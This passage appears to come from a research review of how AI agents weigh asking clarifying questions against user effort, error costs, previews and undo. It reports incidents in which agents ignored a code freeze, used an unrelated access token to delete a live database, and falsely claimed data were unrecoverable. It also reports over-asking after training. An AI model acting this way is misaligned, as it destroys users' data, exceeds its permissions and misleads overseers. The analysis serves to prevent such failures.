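Most of the improvement in task success came without the effort reward, which added about three points on each task. The reward mainly doubled the share of low-effort coding sessions. However, this measure partly reflects task success, because a session also counted as high-effort if the agent gave a wrong answer without asking anything.

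The average number of questions per coding session rose from 0.5 to 1.2, and most of the added questions were low-effort. Medium-effort questions became more common early in training and then declined. Without the effort reward, the agent asked more and more medium- and high-effort questions. After training, the agent asked at least one question on every vague coding task, compared with half before training. It still rarely asked when the request was complete.

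A preliminary experiment compared different combinations of penalties and bonuses:

| Reward for questions | Questions per session | Good questions per session | Share that were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.65 | 2.39 | 51% |
| Penalties | 0.81 | 0.72 | 90% |
| Penalties and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 93% |

The penalties removed most of the bad questions but also more than half of the good ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on how useful the answers to those good questions would have been.

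The effort grades depend on what the task description contains, which may differ from what a real user knows. In one example, the simulated user listed the exact steps that triggered an error. The question counted as low-effort because the steps were in the bug report, but a real user might have had to reproduce the bug to find them.

Sun and colleagues also had 33 people with programming experience work with the agents on 100 bug reports. The trained agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, and participants thought the number of questions was about right in 79%. They gave it an average overall rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the untrained model and 3.79 for GPT-5. It resolved 71% of the problems, compared with 70% for the untrained model and 85% for GPT-5. But it asked more high-effort questions than either. The researchers attribute this partly to the difference between simulated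 and real effort. Some participants complained that it kept asking for details they could not provide, even though they could see the full bug report and the correct fix, neither of which ordinary users would have.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, rewarded a small model for asking about important information that users were likely to have. For example, a user can say which web address appears in an error message, but probably not what state a program's cache is in. A coding agent fixed 36.8% of bugs with either this model's questions or GPT-5's, but this model asked the user an average of 3.0 questions, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the complete bug report contained the answer, so this result has the same weakness as the effort grades.

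Extra questions can also harm the agent's work. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) reports that allowing a moderate number of questions raised success on airline and retail tasks from about 15% to over 21%, but allowing more either didn't help further or lowered the success rate. The paper suggests that useless exchanges fill the conversation with text that distracts the agent.

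### Charging for the user's time by the word

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, charge for everything the user reads and writes. They count it in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and subtract

min(λ × number of tokens, 1)

from the reward for a conversation. For coding and math problems, λ was 0.0005, so a question and reply totalling 100 tokens cost 0.05. The reward for each message also depends on a simulation of the next two turns. A question can therefore earn back its cost if it prevents a long, wrong answer that the user would have to read and correct.

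This charge includes reading time, which the effort grades leave out. But like REVOIR's word budgets, it doesn't account for how hard a question is to answer.

For writing documents, λ was only 0.0001, so the same 100 tokens added a penalty of 0.01. Wu and colleagues chose the lower value because documents vary greatly in length and the penalty would otherwise often reach its maximum of 1. They did not base the choice on evidence that time matters less to people who are writing. The maximum also weakens the penalty in long conversations. At λ = 0.0005, the penalty reaches its maximum at 2,000 tokens, and even the most concise version of the model averaged 2,370 tokens per conversation in the math tests, so any further question would add nothing to the penalty.

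The researchers timed 201 people as they wrote a document with one of three assistants. Those who used the trained model took 10.4% less time than those who used the untrained one, and 15.6% less than those whose assistant had only been told to ask questions. But every conversation had to last at least eight turns, so the study could not show whether good questions let people finish in fewer than eight.

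Training also led to more unnecessary questions. In a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions and 28% of clear ones, while GPT-4o did so on 15% and 4%.

### Why the best time to ask may be a few steps in

On a long task, the assistant also has to decide when to ask. Work built on a misreading may have to be redone, and the amount of such work grows with every step. But an early question may turn out to be unnecessary.

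*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent preparing a quarterly report without knowing whether the user means calendar or fiscal quarters. The following numbers are invented. The report takes 40 steps, and each step built on the wrong quarters costs $0.50 to redo. A question costs the user $2. In half of all companies the two kinds of quarter are the same, and the agent will find out whether they are when it opens the accounts at step 5. If they differ, the agent's guess is wrong 40% of the time. The user notices a wrong report immediately, so the only loss is the rework.

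| When the agent asks | Chance that it has to ask | Expected cost of the question | Expected cost of rework | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before starting | 100% | $2.00 | $0 | $2.00 |
| After 5 steps | 50% | $1.00 | $0.50 | **$1.50** |
| After 20 steps | 50% | $1.00 | $2.00 | $3.00 |
| After 35 steps | 50% | $1.00 | $3.50 | $4.50 |
| Never | 0% | $0 | $4.00 | $4.00 |

In the 20-step row, rework costs 0.5 × 0.4 × 20 × $0.50 = $2. The agent should start work, open the accounts and ask only if the quarters differ. By step 35 it should finish the report without asking, because an answer could save only the last five steps.

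In general, let m be the chance that the question will turn out to matter, s the number of steps before the agent finds out, and r the cost of redoing a step. Waiting is better than asking at the start when

(1 − m)c > m(1 − p)rs

The left side is the expected saving from not having to ask, and the right side is the expected cost of rework. In the example these are $1 and $0.50. If each step cost more than $1 to redo, the agent should ask before starting. It should also ask first if an early step can't be undone, such as sending figures to investors.

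An agent can sometimes find out whether a question matters without waiting. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method in which coding agents use semantic checks and the results of running code to find the choices with real consequences, and ask the developer only about those. The method's effect on developers' effort is still untested.

### How the value of an answer changed during real tasks

Gulati and colleagues measured how useful an answer was at different points in a task. They used 84 tasks from *LHAW* (2026), a collection of long tasks with details removed. The agent could not ask questions. Instead, the researchers supplied the missing detail in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." They sent this message after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the same model normally needed with full instructions. In other runs, the agent got the detail at the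 start or never.

The more than 6,000 runs used tasks from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas (short tasks with software tools), TheAgentCompany (office work) and SWE-Bench Pro (coding). The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, on the tool tasks only, DeepSeek V3.2. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Missing detail | Given at the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never given |
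|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool tasks: the goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Tool tasks: where to find the input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Coding: the goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Coding: the input | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Coding: a constraint on the solution | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

Subtracting the last column gives the value of the answer. On the tool tasks, learning the goal was worth 38 percentage points at 10% of the way through the task, 10 points at 30%, and 4 points at halfway. If a completed task is worth $20, those answers are worth $7.60, $2.00 and $0.80, so an agent should ask a question that costs $1 at either of the earlier points but not at halfway.

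Gulati and colleagues conclude that agents should check the goal within the first few actions but can leave questions about inputs until about halfway. For tool tasks, their results support checking the goal early but only weakly support leaving inputs until later. An answer about the input also lost most of its value by the 30% mark, falling from 13 points to 3. On coding tasks, an answer about the goal kept its value longer than one about the input, and was still worth 25 points near the end, compared with 12 for the input. The type of task may therefore matter as much as the type of missing information. Each figure combines only 18 to 31 pairs of tasks and models, so differences of several points could be due to chance.

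The abstract also states that an answer after the halfway point is worse than none. This was true of answers about inputs on the tool tasks, where success fell to 25% with a very late answer, compared with 33% without one. But in all three coding rows, even the latest answers were much better than none. The office tasks showed no clear pattern, since agents completed at most 29% of them even with full instructions.

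The researchers also counted how many of the agent's actions before it received the answer were ones it did not take when given full instructions. They treat this as an upper limit on wasted work, because some of those actions may have been useful exploration. On office tasks, the share of such actions rose from 0% for the earliest answer to 22% for the latest. The first few actions, such as opening a browser, were needed whatever the user meant, so the agent could have completed them before asking without wasting work. On tool tasks, up to 38% of the work before even the earliest answer was wasted.

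When the agents could ask questions during office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked its first one 43% of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway through. On the tool tasks, an answer about the goal would have helped little by that point.

The forced messages were always correct and required no effort from the user. In 19 of the 84 tasks, agents could succeed without the missing detail, so asking about it would probably have wasted the user's time. The experiment also left out the wait for a reply. If a user replies as slowly as some of Friday's users did, the agent should ask earlier and do other work while it waits.

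### What a penalty learned in training hides

A designer can calculate LookOut's thresholds from its utilities, and users could change them. An agent trained with penalties has no such numbers to inspect. The penalties affect its behavior during training, but the trained agent may not follow them exactly. To find out when it asks, a designer has to test it on the same ambiguous request with different stakes.

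The penalties also weigh user effort against task success at the same ratio for every task. Sun and colleagues set the penalty for a high-effort question at half the reward for completing a task. This values ten minutes of searching through documents at $2.50 if the task is worth $5, and at $250 if it is worth $500. Because the reward treats all completed tasks as equally valuable, an agent that learned this rule would ask for too little help on the tasks where mistakes are most expensive.

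Stated preferences allow some variation between users. Some simulated users answered only multiple-choice questions, others answered only at the beginning, and others wanted no questions. With a user who wanted none, the agent lost one point for asking anything, which was as much as it could earn by completing the task. It therefore had no reason to ask even when a mistake would be disastrous, which is probably not what most people mean when they say they dislike questions.

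Instructions can also change the trade-off without retraining. *LHAW* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three instructions, which described the user as waiting to answer questions, available but working on other things, or too busy to be disturbed except to prevent a factual failure. Each question improved the agent's results more when the instructions described the user's time as more valuable. A designer can use such instructions to make an agent more selective, but "very busy" doesn't quantify the burden of a question, and another model may interpret it differently.

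## Deleted files and databases, and what a misreading costs

In most of the experiments so far, the penalty for a mistake was lost points. Since 2025, coding and email agents have deleted real people's databases, drives and inboxes, and the owners' reports give some evidence of the harm an error does. Many of these errors weren't misreadings, and a better rule for when to ask would not have prevented them.

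### A misread archive

*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026), by the engineer Alexey Grigorev, describes the clearest misreading. In February 2026 Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud service. He managed his cloud systems with Terraform, which keeps a list of the servers and databases it has created. The list was still on his old computer, so Terraform found no list on the new one and began to create a second copy of everything.

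Grigorev stopped the agent and told it to delete only the new duplicates. While it was removing them, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could compare the old list with the new resources. The agent instead replaced the current list with the old one, which described the live system behind DataTalks.Club, Grigorev's platform for online courses. It then said it would run "terraform destroy", which deletes everything on the current list, because this would be cleaner than deleting items individually. The command deleted the automatic backups and the database itself, which held two and a half years of homework and projects.

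The instruction to delete only duplicates was clear, but the agent misread what the old folder was for. Grigorev could have answered "Should this list replace the current one?" in seconds. A vaguer question might not have helped, because he saw the "terraform destroy" message and let the agent continue. It seemed logical to use Terraform to delete what Terraform had created. He would probably have said yes to "Shall I run terraform destroy?" too, but not to "This will delete the course database. Continue?"

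Amazon found a backup that Grigorev could not see and restored the data 24 hours after the deletion. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to the setup mistake on the new computer, and Grigorev blames himself for letting the agent run the commands. Claude had advised him to keep the new website separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save $5 to $10 a month.

### Ignored instructions and technical faults

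Other agents destroyed data for different reasons:

| Date and tool | What the user wanted | What the agent did | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Replit | no changes during a code freeze | deleted a live database | ignored instruction |
| November 2025, Google Antigravity | clear a server's cache | erased the whole D: drive | wrong file path |
| February 2026, OpenClaw | suggest emails to delete, then wait | deleted over 200 emails | instruction possibly lost |
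| April 2026, Cursor | a routine task in a test environment | deleted a live database and its backups | unrequested action, against a written rule |
| September 2026, Claude Code | change only a copy | deleted about 48,000 original files | misread folder links |
| November 2026, Claude | renumber pages in old lecture notes | deleted a syllabus and a year of notes | unclear |

The Replit user was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr.AI, and the deletion happened during his 12-day coding experiment, according to NDTV. The agent told him he could not restore the database, but Fortune (2025) reports he recovered the data himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised a refund. Replit then added automatic separation of test and live databases and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Lowering the agent's threshold for asking would not have helped, since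 it had already ignored a ban on changes, but separate databases protect the user even when the agent ignores instructions.

The inbox belonged to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. She had told OpenClaw, an open-source agent, "don't action until I tell you to", and TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox. According to LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error*, the failure occurred during compaction, when an agent shortens a long conversation to fit the model's memory. If compaction removed the instruction to wait, the agent had no reason to ask before acting. The small test inbox may never have required compaction, which would make those weeks of success poor evidence of how the agent would handle the real one.

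In the Antigravity and Claude Code cases, the agents apparently understood the request but were wrong about what a command would affect. According to Windows Central, Antigravity's agent wrote afterwards that it had targeted the root of the drive instead of the project folder. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the Claude Code deletion to folders that lead to a different location on the disk. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, cautions that nobody has independently verified this case. Cross also covers the November deletion of law professor William Baude's files, and lists a misread instruction, a software bug and overly broad permissions as possible causes.

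Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* describes the April case. Crane's company, PocketOS, makes software for car-rental firms. Its agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a problem with login credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but nothing in the task called for deleting a volume, so the agent did not misread the request.

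### The parts of error cost

Bohus estimated error costs from whether phone calls succeeded, which leaves out most of what these users lost. The direct loss is the value of whatever is gone for good, which for lecture notes is mainly the time it takes to rewrite them. The AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D: Drive* records that recovery of the drive largely failed and Google said it was investigating. In October 2026, an agent reportedly wiped a finished season of television weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

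Even when the data survive, someone has to restore them. Grigorev bought a support plan that added about 10% to his cloud bill, and he rebuilt other parts of the system while he waited for the database. Crane at first had only a three-month-old backup. Customers who had joined after that backup were missing from the restored database, but the payment service was still charging them. Crane expected this to take weeks to sort out.

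The longer an error goes unnoticed, the more harm it can do, because someone may build new work on the wrong version of a file or a backup may expire. Noticing an error quickly helps only if the user can still stop or undo it. Yue saw the agent deleting her email but couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to her computer. The PocketOS deletion took only nine seconds. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that oversight does not require people to approve every action, provided they can intervene when it matters. For a deletion that fast, users have to intervene before it starts.

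Much of the harm may fall on people other than the user. On the morning after the PocketOS deletion, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had lost their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Euronews (2026) reports that Crane confirmed on the Monday that the data had been recovered, too late to help the Saturday customers. An error cost based only on the user's willingness to pay would include the harm to these customers only to the extent that the user cares about them.

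Lost trust is the hardest cost to estimate. Lemkin wrote that he would never trust Replit again, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. Grigorev now reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself. If this takes ten minutes a week and his time is worth $60 an hour, it costs him $520 a year. But if the agent was too unreliable to run those commands, the review is a sensible precaution. A designer should count lost trust as a cost only when it leads users to give up help that was worth the risk.

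### How backups change the decision

These parts give a formula for the error cost:

L = qR + (1 − q)D + H + T

Here q is the chance of restoring what the agent destroyed, R is the cost of restoring it, and D is the direct loss if nobody can restore it. H is the harm done before the repair, including harm to other people, and T is the cost of lost trust. Together, q and R measure how reversible the action is.

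Suppose an agent is about to delete some files and has a 3% chance of having misread the request. A wrong deletion costs $2,000 if it is permanent and $20 if the user can restore the files. H and T are zero for now. With a 95% chance that the user can restore the files, a wrong deletion costs 0.95 × $20 + 0.05 × $2,000 = $119 on average. Asking a question costs $5.

| Chance of restoring the files | Average cost of a wrong deletion | Expected loss at a 3% chance of misreading | Best choice |
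|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no backups) | $2,000 | $60.00 | ask |
| 90% | $218 | $6.54 | ask |
| 95% | $119 | $3.57 | delete |
| 99% | $39.80 | $1.19 | delete |

The choice changes when backups are about 93% reliable, so the designer has to know their reliability quite precisely. Even at 95%, permanent losses account for $100 of the $119, so making restoration cheaper would help much less than making it more reliable.

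The expected loss depends on the chance of recovery after a wrong deletion, which can be much lower than after an ordinary disk failure. Grigorev's command deleted his automatic backups along with the database, and Railway kept Crane's backups in the volume that the agent deleted. If one wrong deletion in ten also destroyed the backups, the chance of recovery in the example would fall from 95% to 85.5%. The expected loss would rise to $9.21, and the agent should ask. Cross notes that Baude got his files back because Dropbox kept old versions that Claude could not reach.

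The time limit on recovery matters too. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* reports that, after the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. If 80% of users notice a wrong deletion within 48 hours and can restore the files for $20, the average cost is $416 and the expected loss is $12.48. Files that people rarely open may therefore need a longer recovery period than files they use every day.

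Harm to others can make it worth asking the user even when the data are safe. If ten customers each lose an hour worth $30 while the user restores the files, H is $300. With a 95% chance of recovery, the expected loss rises from $3.57 to $12.57.

The 3% covers only misreadings, but an agent can also be wrong about what a command will delete. Suppose the chance of that is a further 2%. Asking "Which files do you mean?" would still be worth only $3.57, because it wouldn't catch the second kind of error. A question that lists the exact files could reveal both kinds and would be worth up to $5.88, enough to justify its $5 cost if the user reads the list carefully.

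### When more will be known later

An irreversible action also removes the chance to use information that arrives later. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed whether to develop a natural area when nobody knows how valuable it will be if preserved. If people will learn more about its value, preserving it now lets them decide later with better information. Economists call the benefit of keeping this choice open an option value, and it exists even for someone who is indifferent to risk.

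The same reasoning applies to an agent clearing out old files. Suppose that keeping a project folder permanently costs $100 in storage, $10 of it in the first month. There is a 30% chance that a colleague needs the folder, in which case losing it would cost $300. The agent will find out within a month whether anyone needs it. The table compares each choice with keeping the folder permanently.

| Choice | Expected benefit |
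|---|---|
| Delete now, permanently | $100 − 0.3 × $300 = $10 |
| Wait a month, then delete if nobody needs it | 0.7 × $90 = $63 |
| Ask now for $5, if the user knows the answer | 0.7 × $100 − $5 = $65 |
| Delete now, but restore for $20 if someone needs it | 0.7 × $100 + 0.3 × ($10 − $20) = $67 |

An agent that considered only permanent deletion and keeping the folder for good would delete it for an expected benefit of $10. It would miss the $63 from waiting, which comes entirely from what the agent will learn during the month. Asking is slightly better than waiting if the user knows the answer, but if nobody knows yet, the agent should wait because asking can't help. If the agent can restore the folder cheaply, it should delete it now, for the same reason that REVOIR acts first when the user can correct it.

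Waiting has no option value if nothing learned later could change the decision. It can also cause irreversible harm, for example when a file containing passwords is publicly visible and someone may copy it at any moment. The agent then has to compare two irreversible losses, and deleting the file immediately may be the cautious choice.

### Lists of risky actions and ratings by models

An agent needs to estimate the stakes before it acts. One method is a fixed list of risky actions that require approval. Crane's agent had a rule against running destructive commands in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user requested them. The agent deleted the volume with curl, a general program for sending web requests, so a filter that looked only for dangerous Git commands would not have stopped it.

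A useful list of commands also has to cover what they affect, because the harm depends on how important the target is. The command that wiped the D: drive, `rmdir`, is a normal way to clear a cache folder. `terraform destroy` is dangerous on a live system but routine on a temporary test system. If wrongly deleting the test system costs $20 and happens 3% of the time, asking first could save at most $0.60 on average.

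A list is useful because separate software can enforce it even when the agent is overconfident. The Git rule was only text in the agent's instructions. Crane argues that hosting providers should require confirmation that an agent can't supply itself, such as approval by text message.

Another method is to have a model rate each action. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic had Claude rate 998,481 tool calls, which are single uses of a tool such as running a command. The risk scale runs from 1, for no consequences if something goes wrong, to 10, for possible substantial harm. A second scale measures how independently the agent was acting. Anthropic averaged the scores for groups of similar actions:

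| Kind of action | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Planting hidden code to steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Installing bug fixes on live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest actions took place in tests. Claude labelled only 0.8% of all actions irreversible. It labelled 80% as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% as having a person involved in some way. An irreversible action can also carry little risk, since nobody can unsend a meeting reminder but a wrong one usually does little harm.

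A whole task is more likely than a single call to include an irreversible action. If such actions were spread evenly across calls, 55% of tasks with 100 calls would include at least one. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so the true share is likely to be lower. Rating calls separately can also miss dangerous combinations. For example, replacing Grigorev's list was easy to undo, but it made the next command disastrous.

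Anthropic's manual checks found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no person was involved, but sometimes saw involvement where there was none. The 73% figure for human involvement is therefore probably too high. Small labelling errors could also change the 0.8% figure for irreversible actions substantially. If Claude wrongly labelled 0.5% of reversible actions as irreversible and missed 30% of the irreversible ones, the true share would be about 0.4%. If it wrongly labelled only 0.1% and missed half, the true share would be 1.4%.

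Agents in these incidents both overestimated and underestimated the damage. The Replit agent said a database was lost when it could be recovered, while Crane's agent, by its own account, guessed that a disastrous deletion was safe. Zhao and colleagues found that agents acted more often when told an action was reversible, so a mistaken belief that an action is reversible can lead directly to a loss.

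Anthropic says the risk scores are better for comparing actions than for judging any one of them. To use them in a cost rule, a designer would have to convert them to dollars. The designer should convert each score before averaging, because converting an average score can understate the loss. Suppose each extra point means ten times the loss, so that a 3 stands for $50 and a 6 for $50,000. A group with equal numbers of both has an average score of 4.5, which converts to about $1,600, but its average loss is $25,025.

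### Rare, very large losses

Estimates of the average error cost are least reliable when most of that cost comes from rare disasters. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 wrong actions cost $20 each and the other costs $1 million. The true average is about $1,020. A designer who examines 500 past mistakes has a 61% chance of seeing no disaster and estimating the average at $20. If the 500 include one disaster, the estimate is about $2,020. At a 3% chance of error, the expected loss is $0.60 using the $20 estimate and $30.60 using the true average, so an agent relying on the $20 estimate would probably skip a $5 question that it should ask.

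The designer has seen no disaster among 500 mistakes, which rules out only disaster rates above about 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A rate of 0.6% would make the average cost about $6,000, so the data are consistent with any average from $20 to $6,000.

Public reports can't supply the missing rate. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the security software company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved, but Cyera has no count of the actions that caused no damage. Dramatic losses are also more likely to reach the news than small ones. Anthropic has data on nearly a million actions but not on the losses they caused, and its study excluded groups of actions that were too small or involved too few customers. A rare but very damaging kind of action could easily fall into one of those groups.

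Expected loss can be the wrong basis for a decision even when it is accurate. A 1% chance of losing $1 million has an expected loss of $10,000. A large company can treat that risk as equivalent to a certain loss of $10,000, but a firm with $500,000 would go bankrupt if the loss occurred, so it could reasonably pay more than $10,000 to remove the risk.

A designer can reduce the problem by limiting what the agent can destroy. Crane had created the access token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete storage volumes. If Railway had offered tokens limited to web addresses, the agent could at worst have taken the service offline until someone corrected the address, a much easier loss to estimate.

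## Previews, drafts and undo in place of questions

Coding assistants now offer several alternatives to a clarifying question. Users can correct the agent's plan before it starts, have it work on a copy of their files, or undo its changes afterwards.

### Plans, prompts and checkpoints in late 2026

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan, but doesn't edit the user's code. The user can approve the plan, rewrite it in a text editor or send it back with comments. According to Cursor's *Plan Mode*, Cursor's agent first asks questions to clarify the requirements, then studies the code and produces a plan that the user can edit before clicking to build it. If the result is wrong, Cursor recommends undoing the changes, making the plan more specific and running it again.

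A permission prompt covers a single action, such as running a command. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent needs approval for most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Since August 2026, the usual starting mode has been auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions and blocks those it classifies as too risky. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's request explicitly relies on them.

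Cursor's agent edits most project files without approval and saves the changes at once, so Cursor tells users to keep their code under version control. By default, Cursor requires approval for terminal commands. OpenAI's Codex can edit files and run commands inside the project folder, but needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends the read-only setting for a folder without version control, presumably because the user couldn't easily undo the agent's edits.

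Checkpoints are automatic snapshots that let the user go back to an earlier state:

| | Claude Code | Cursor |
|---|---|---|
| When it saves a checkpoint | before each prompt from the user | at each prompt that leads to code changes |
| What the user can restore | files, the conversation or both | files |
| What it does not track | changes made by shell commands, most edits by helper agents | the user's own edits |

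Checkpoints can't undo some actions, such as sending an email. Anthropic warns that rewinding can't reverse file changes made by shell commands, which are often used to delete files. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes snapshots that also include connected databases. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) gave its Copilot command-line assistant an undo that restores the files Copilot changed while keeping later edits.

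Claude Code can also work in a separate copy of the project, with its own files and branch of the version history. When users leave a session with unsaved work, they choose whether to keep or delete the copy. Anthropic blocks direct edits to the main copy during such a session, but a shell command that copies a file can still write there.

### A question, a preview or an undo

The following numbers are invented. There is a 20% chance that the assistant has misread a request. Answering a question takes the user 2 minutes and shows which interpretation is right. Reading a preview takes half a minute, and the user catches 80% of misreadings this way and fixes each in 1 minute. The user loses 30 minutes to each misreading they miss. If the assistant acts first, undoing and redoing the work takes the user 4 minutes per misreading.

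| Option | Minutes spent every time | Average minutes spent on misreadings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 2 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Preview | 0.5 | 0.2 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 30) = 1.36 | 1.86 |
| Act, with undo | 0 | 0.2 × 4 = 0.80 | **0.80** |

Acting first is clearly best here. Showing a preview would be better than acting first if undoing and redoing the work took more than 9.3 minutes, and asking a question would be better than acting first if it took more than 10.

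The comparison favors undo, however, because it assumes the user notices every misreading in the finished work but only 80% of those in the preview. The next table applies the same share to both and again adds 30 minutes for each misreading the user misses.

| Share of misreadings noticed | Question | Preview | Act, with undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.00 | **0.99** | 1.06 |
| 80% | 2.00 | 1.86 | **1.84** |
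| 60% | **2.00** | 3.02 | 2.88 |

If the user notices a mistake 80% of the time, the three options take nearly the same time on average. Below about 77%, asking is best. Users may well notice mistakes more often in finished work than in a plan, since they can run a program and see what it does. But if they notice the mistake only after building on the work, redoing it will take longer than 4 minutes.

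With the original numbers, the preview is better than the question only if the chance of a misreading is below 22%. At a 5% chance, the preview takes 0.84 minutes on average and acting first takes 0.20, while the question still takes 2.

The example may also make asking look better than it is. If one misreading in ten remains after the user answers, the total for asking rises to 2.6 minutes. An assistant can also ask only about doubts it has, while a plan may reveal a misreading it never suspected, because the plan describes the whole job and not just the uncertain part.

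Questions and previews both leave the agent idle until the user responds. Suppose the user is away for 20 minutes, and each minute of delay is as bad for them as losing six seconds of their own time. The wait then adds the equivalent of 2 minutes of the user's time to both options and nothing to acting first. This is a strong reason to act first on long tasks, if undo covers everything the agent might change.

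### How carefully people read what they approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate would be reasonable even if people read every one. To test whether people were paying attention, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a test environment and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

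The testers caught 13.6% of these commands. Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's reviewing model blocked 89% of the same commands. In the worked example, if a preview caught only 13.6% of misreadings, the average time lost would be 5.7 minutes, almost three times as much as with the question.

Real users are probably more careful than testers whose own code isn't at risk. Anthropic also published the study to justify a change to its own product. A planted dangerous command should be easier to spot than a misreading, because it looks wrong to anyone who reads it, whereas a user can recognize a misreading only by comparing the action with what they wanted.

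The same article reports that users reject 39% of plans. This suggests that they read plans more closely than permission prompts, although a plan also contains more to disagree with. The rejection rate doesn't measure the share of misreadings that users catch, which is required for the comparison.

People without a software background were more careful in a simulation by Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. They supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, including emails, an airport trip and purchases. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. The 113 participants worked under one of three systems:

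| | Approve every action | A model decides which actions need approval | Set four rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

Participants asked to approve or reject each action took about eight seconds per action and approved 40% of those they hadn't requested. Some of these approvals were probably deliberate, since 88% of participants let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which they may have found helpful. Excluding that action, they approved 32% of unrequested actions.

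Participants used the advance rules to set whether the agent could take a certain kind of action, such as spending money, without asking, only after asking, or never. These rules could have settled many questions before the day began, but participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. When prompted, they approved two thirds of the actions they had not requested. Yan recruited some people for this group after random assignment had ended, so part of the difference may be due to who took part.

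Developers' own accounts also suggest that many approve without reading. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests, and participants could choose several answers:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Reads requests carefully | 48% |
| Skims them | 34% |
| Approves by default | 21% |
| Has become less careful over time | 34% |
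| Checks requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully | 77% |

The last row is encouraging, because people seem to pay most attention to the actions where an error would do the most harm. But in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 64% of 203 developers said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share was still 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, so a developer who checks the finished code carefully may have approved the command that produced it without close review.

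The wording of prompts contributes to the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had approved actions automatically in 80 of these, and the prompt was uninformative in 31, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could contain anything.

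Showing users what an action will change may help them review it more carefully. Among developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, those who inspected the exact changes to files were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. But careful people may be more likely both to inspect changes and to review actions closely, so the survey can't show that a better display would make anyone more careful.

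### Stated assumptions and several versions

An assistant can also say "I've assumed calendar quarters" and carry on. Suppose this takes the user six seconds to read. If they notice that the assumption is wrong, they lose 2 minutes redoing the work, and if they miss it, they lose 30 minutes. If the assumption has a 20% chance of being wrong, stating it takes less of the user's time on average than the 2-minute question, provided the user notices more than about 73% of wrong assumptions.

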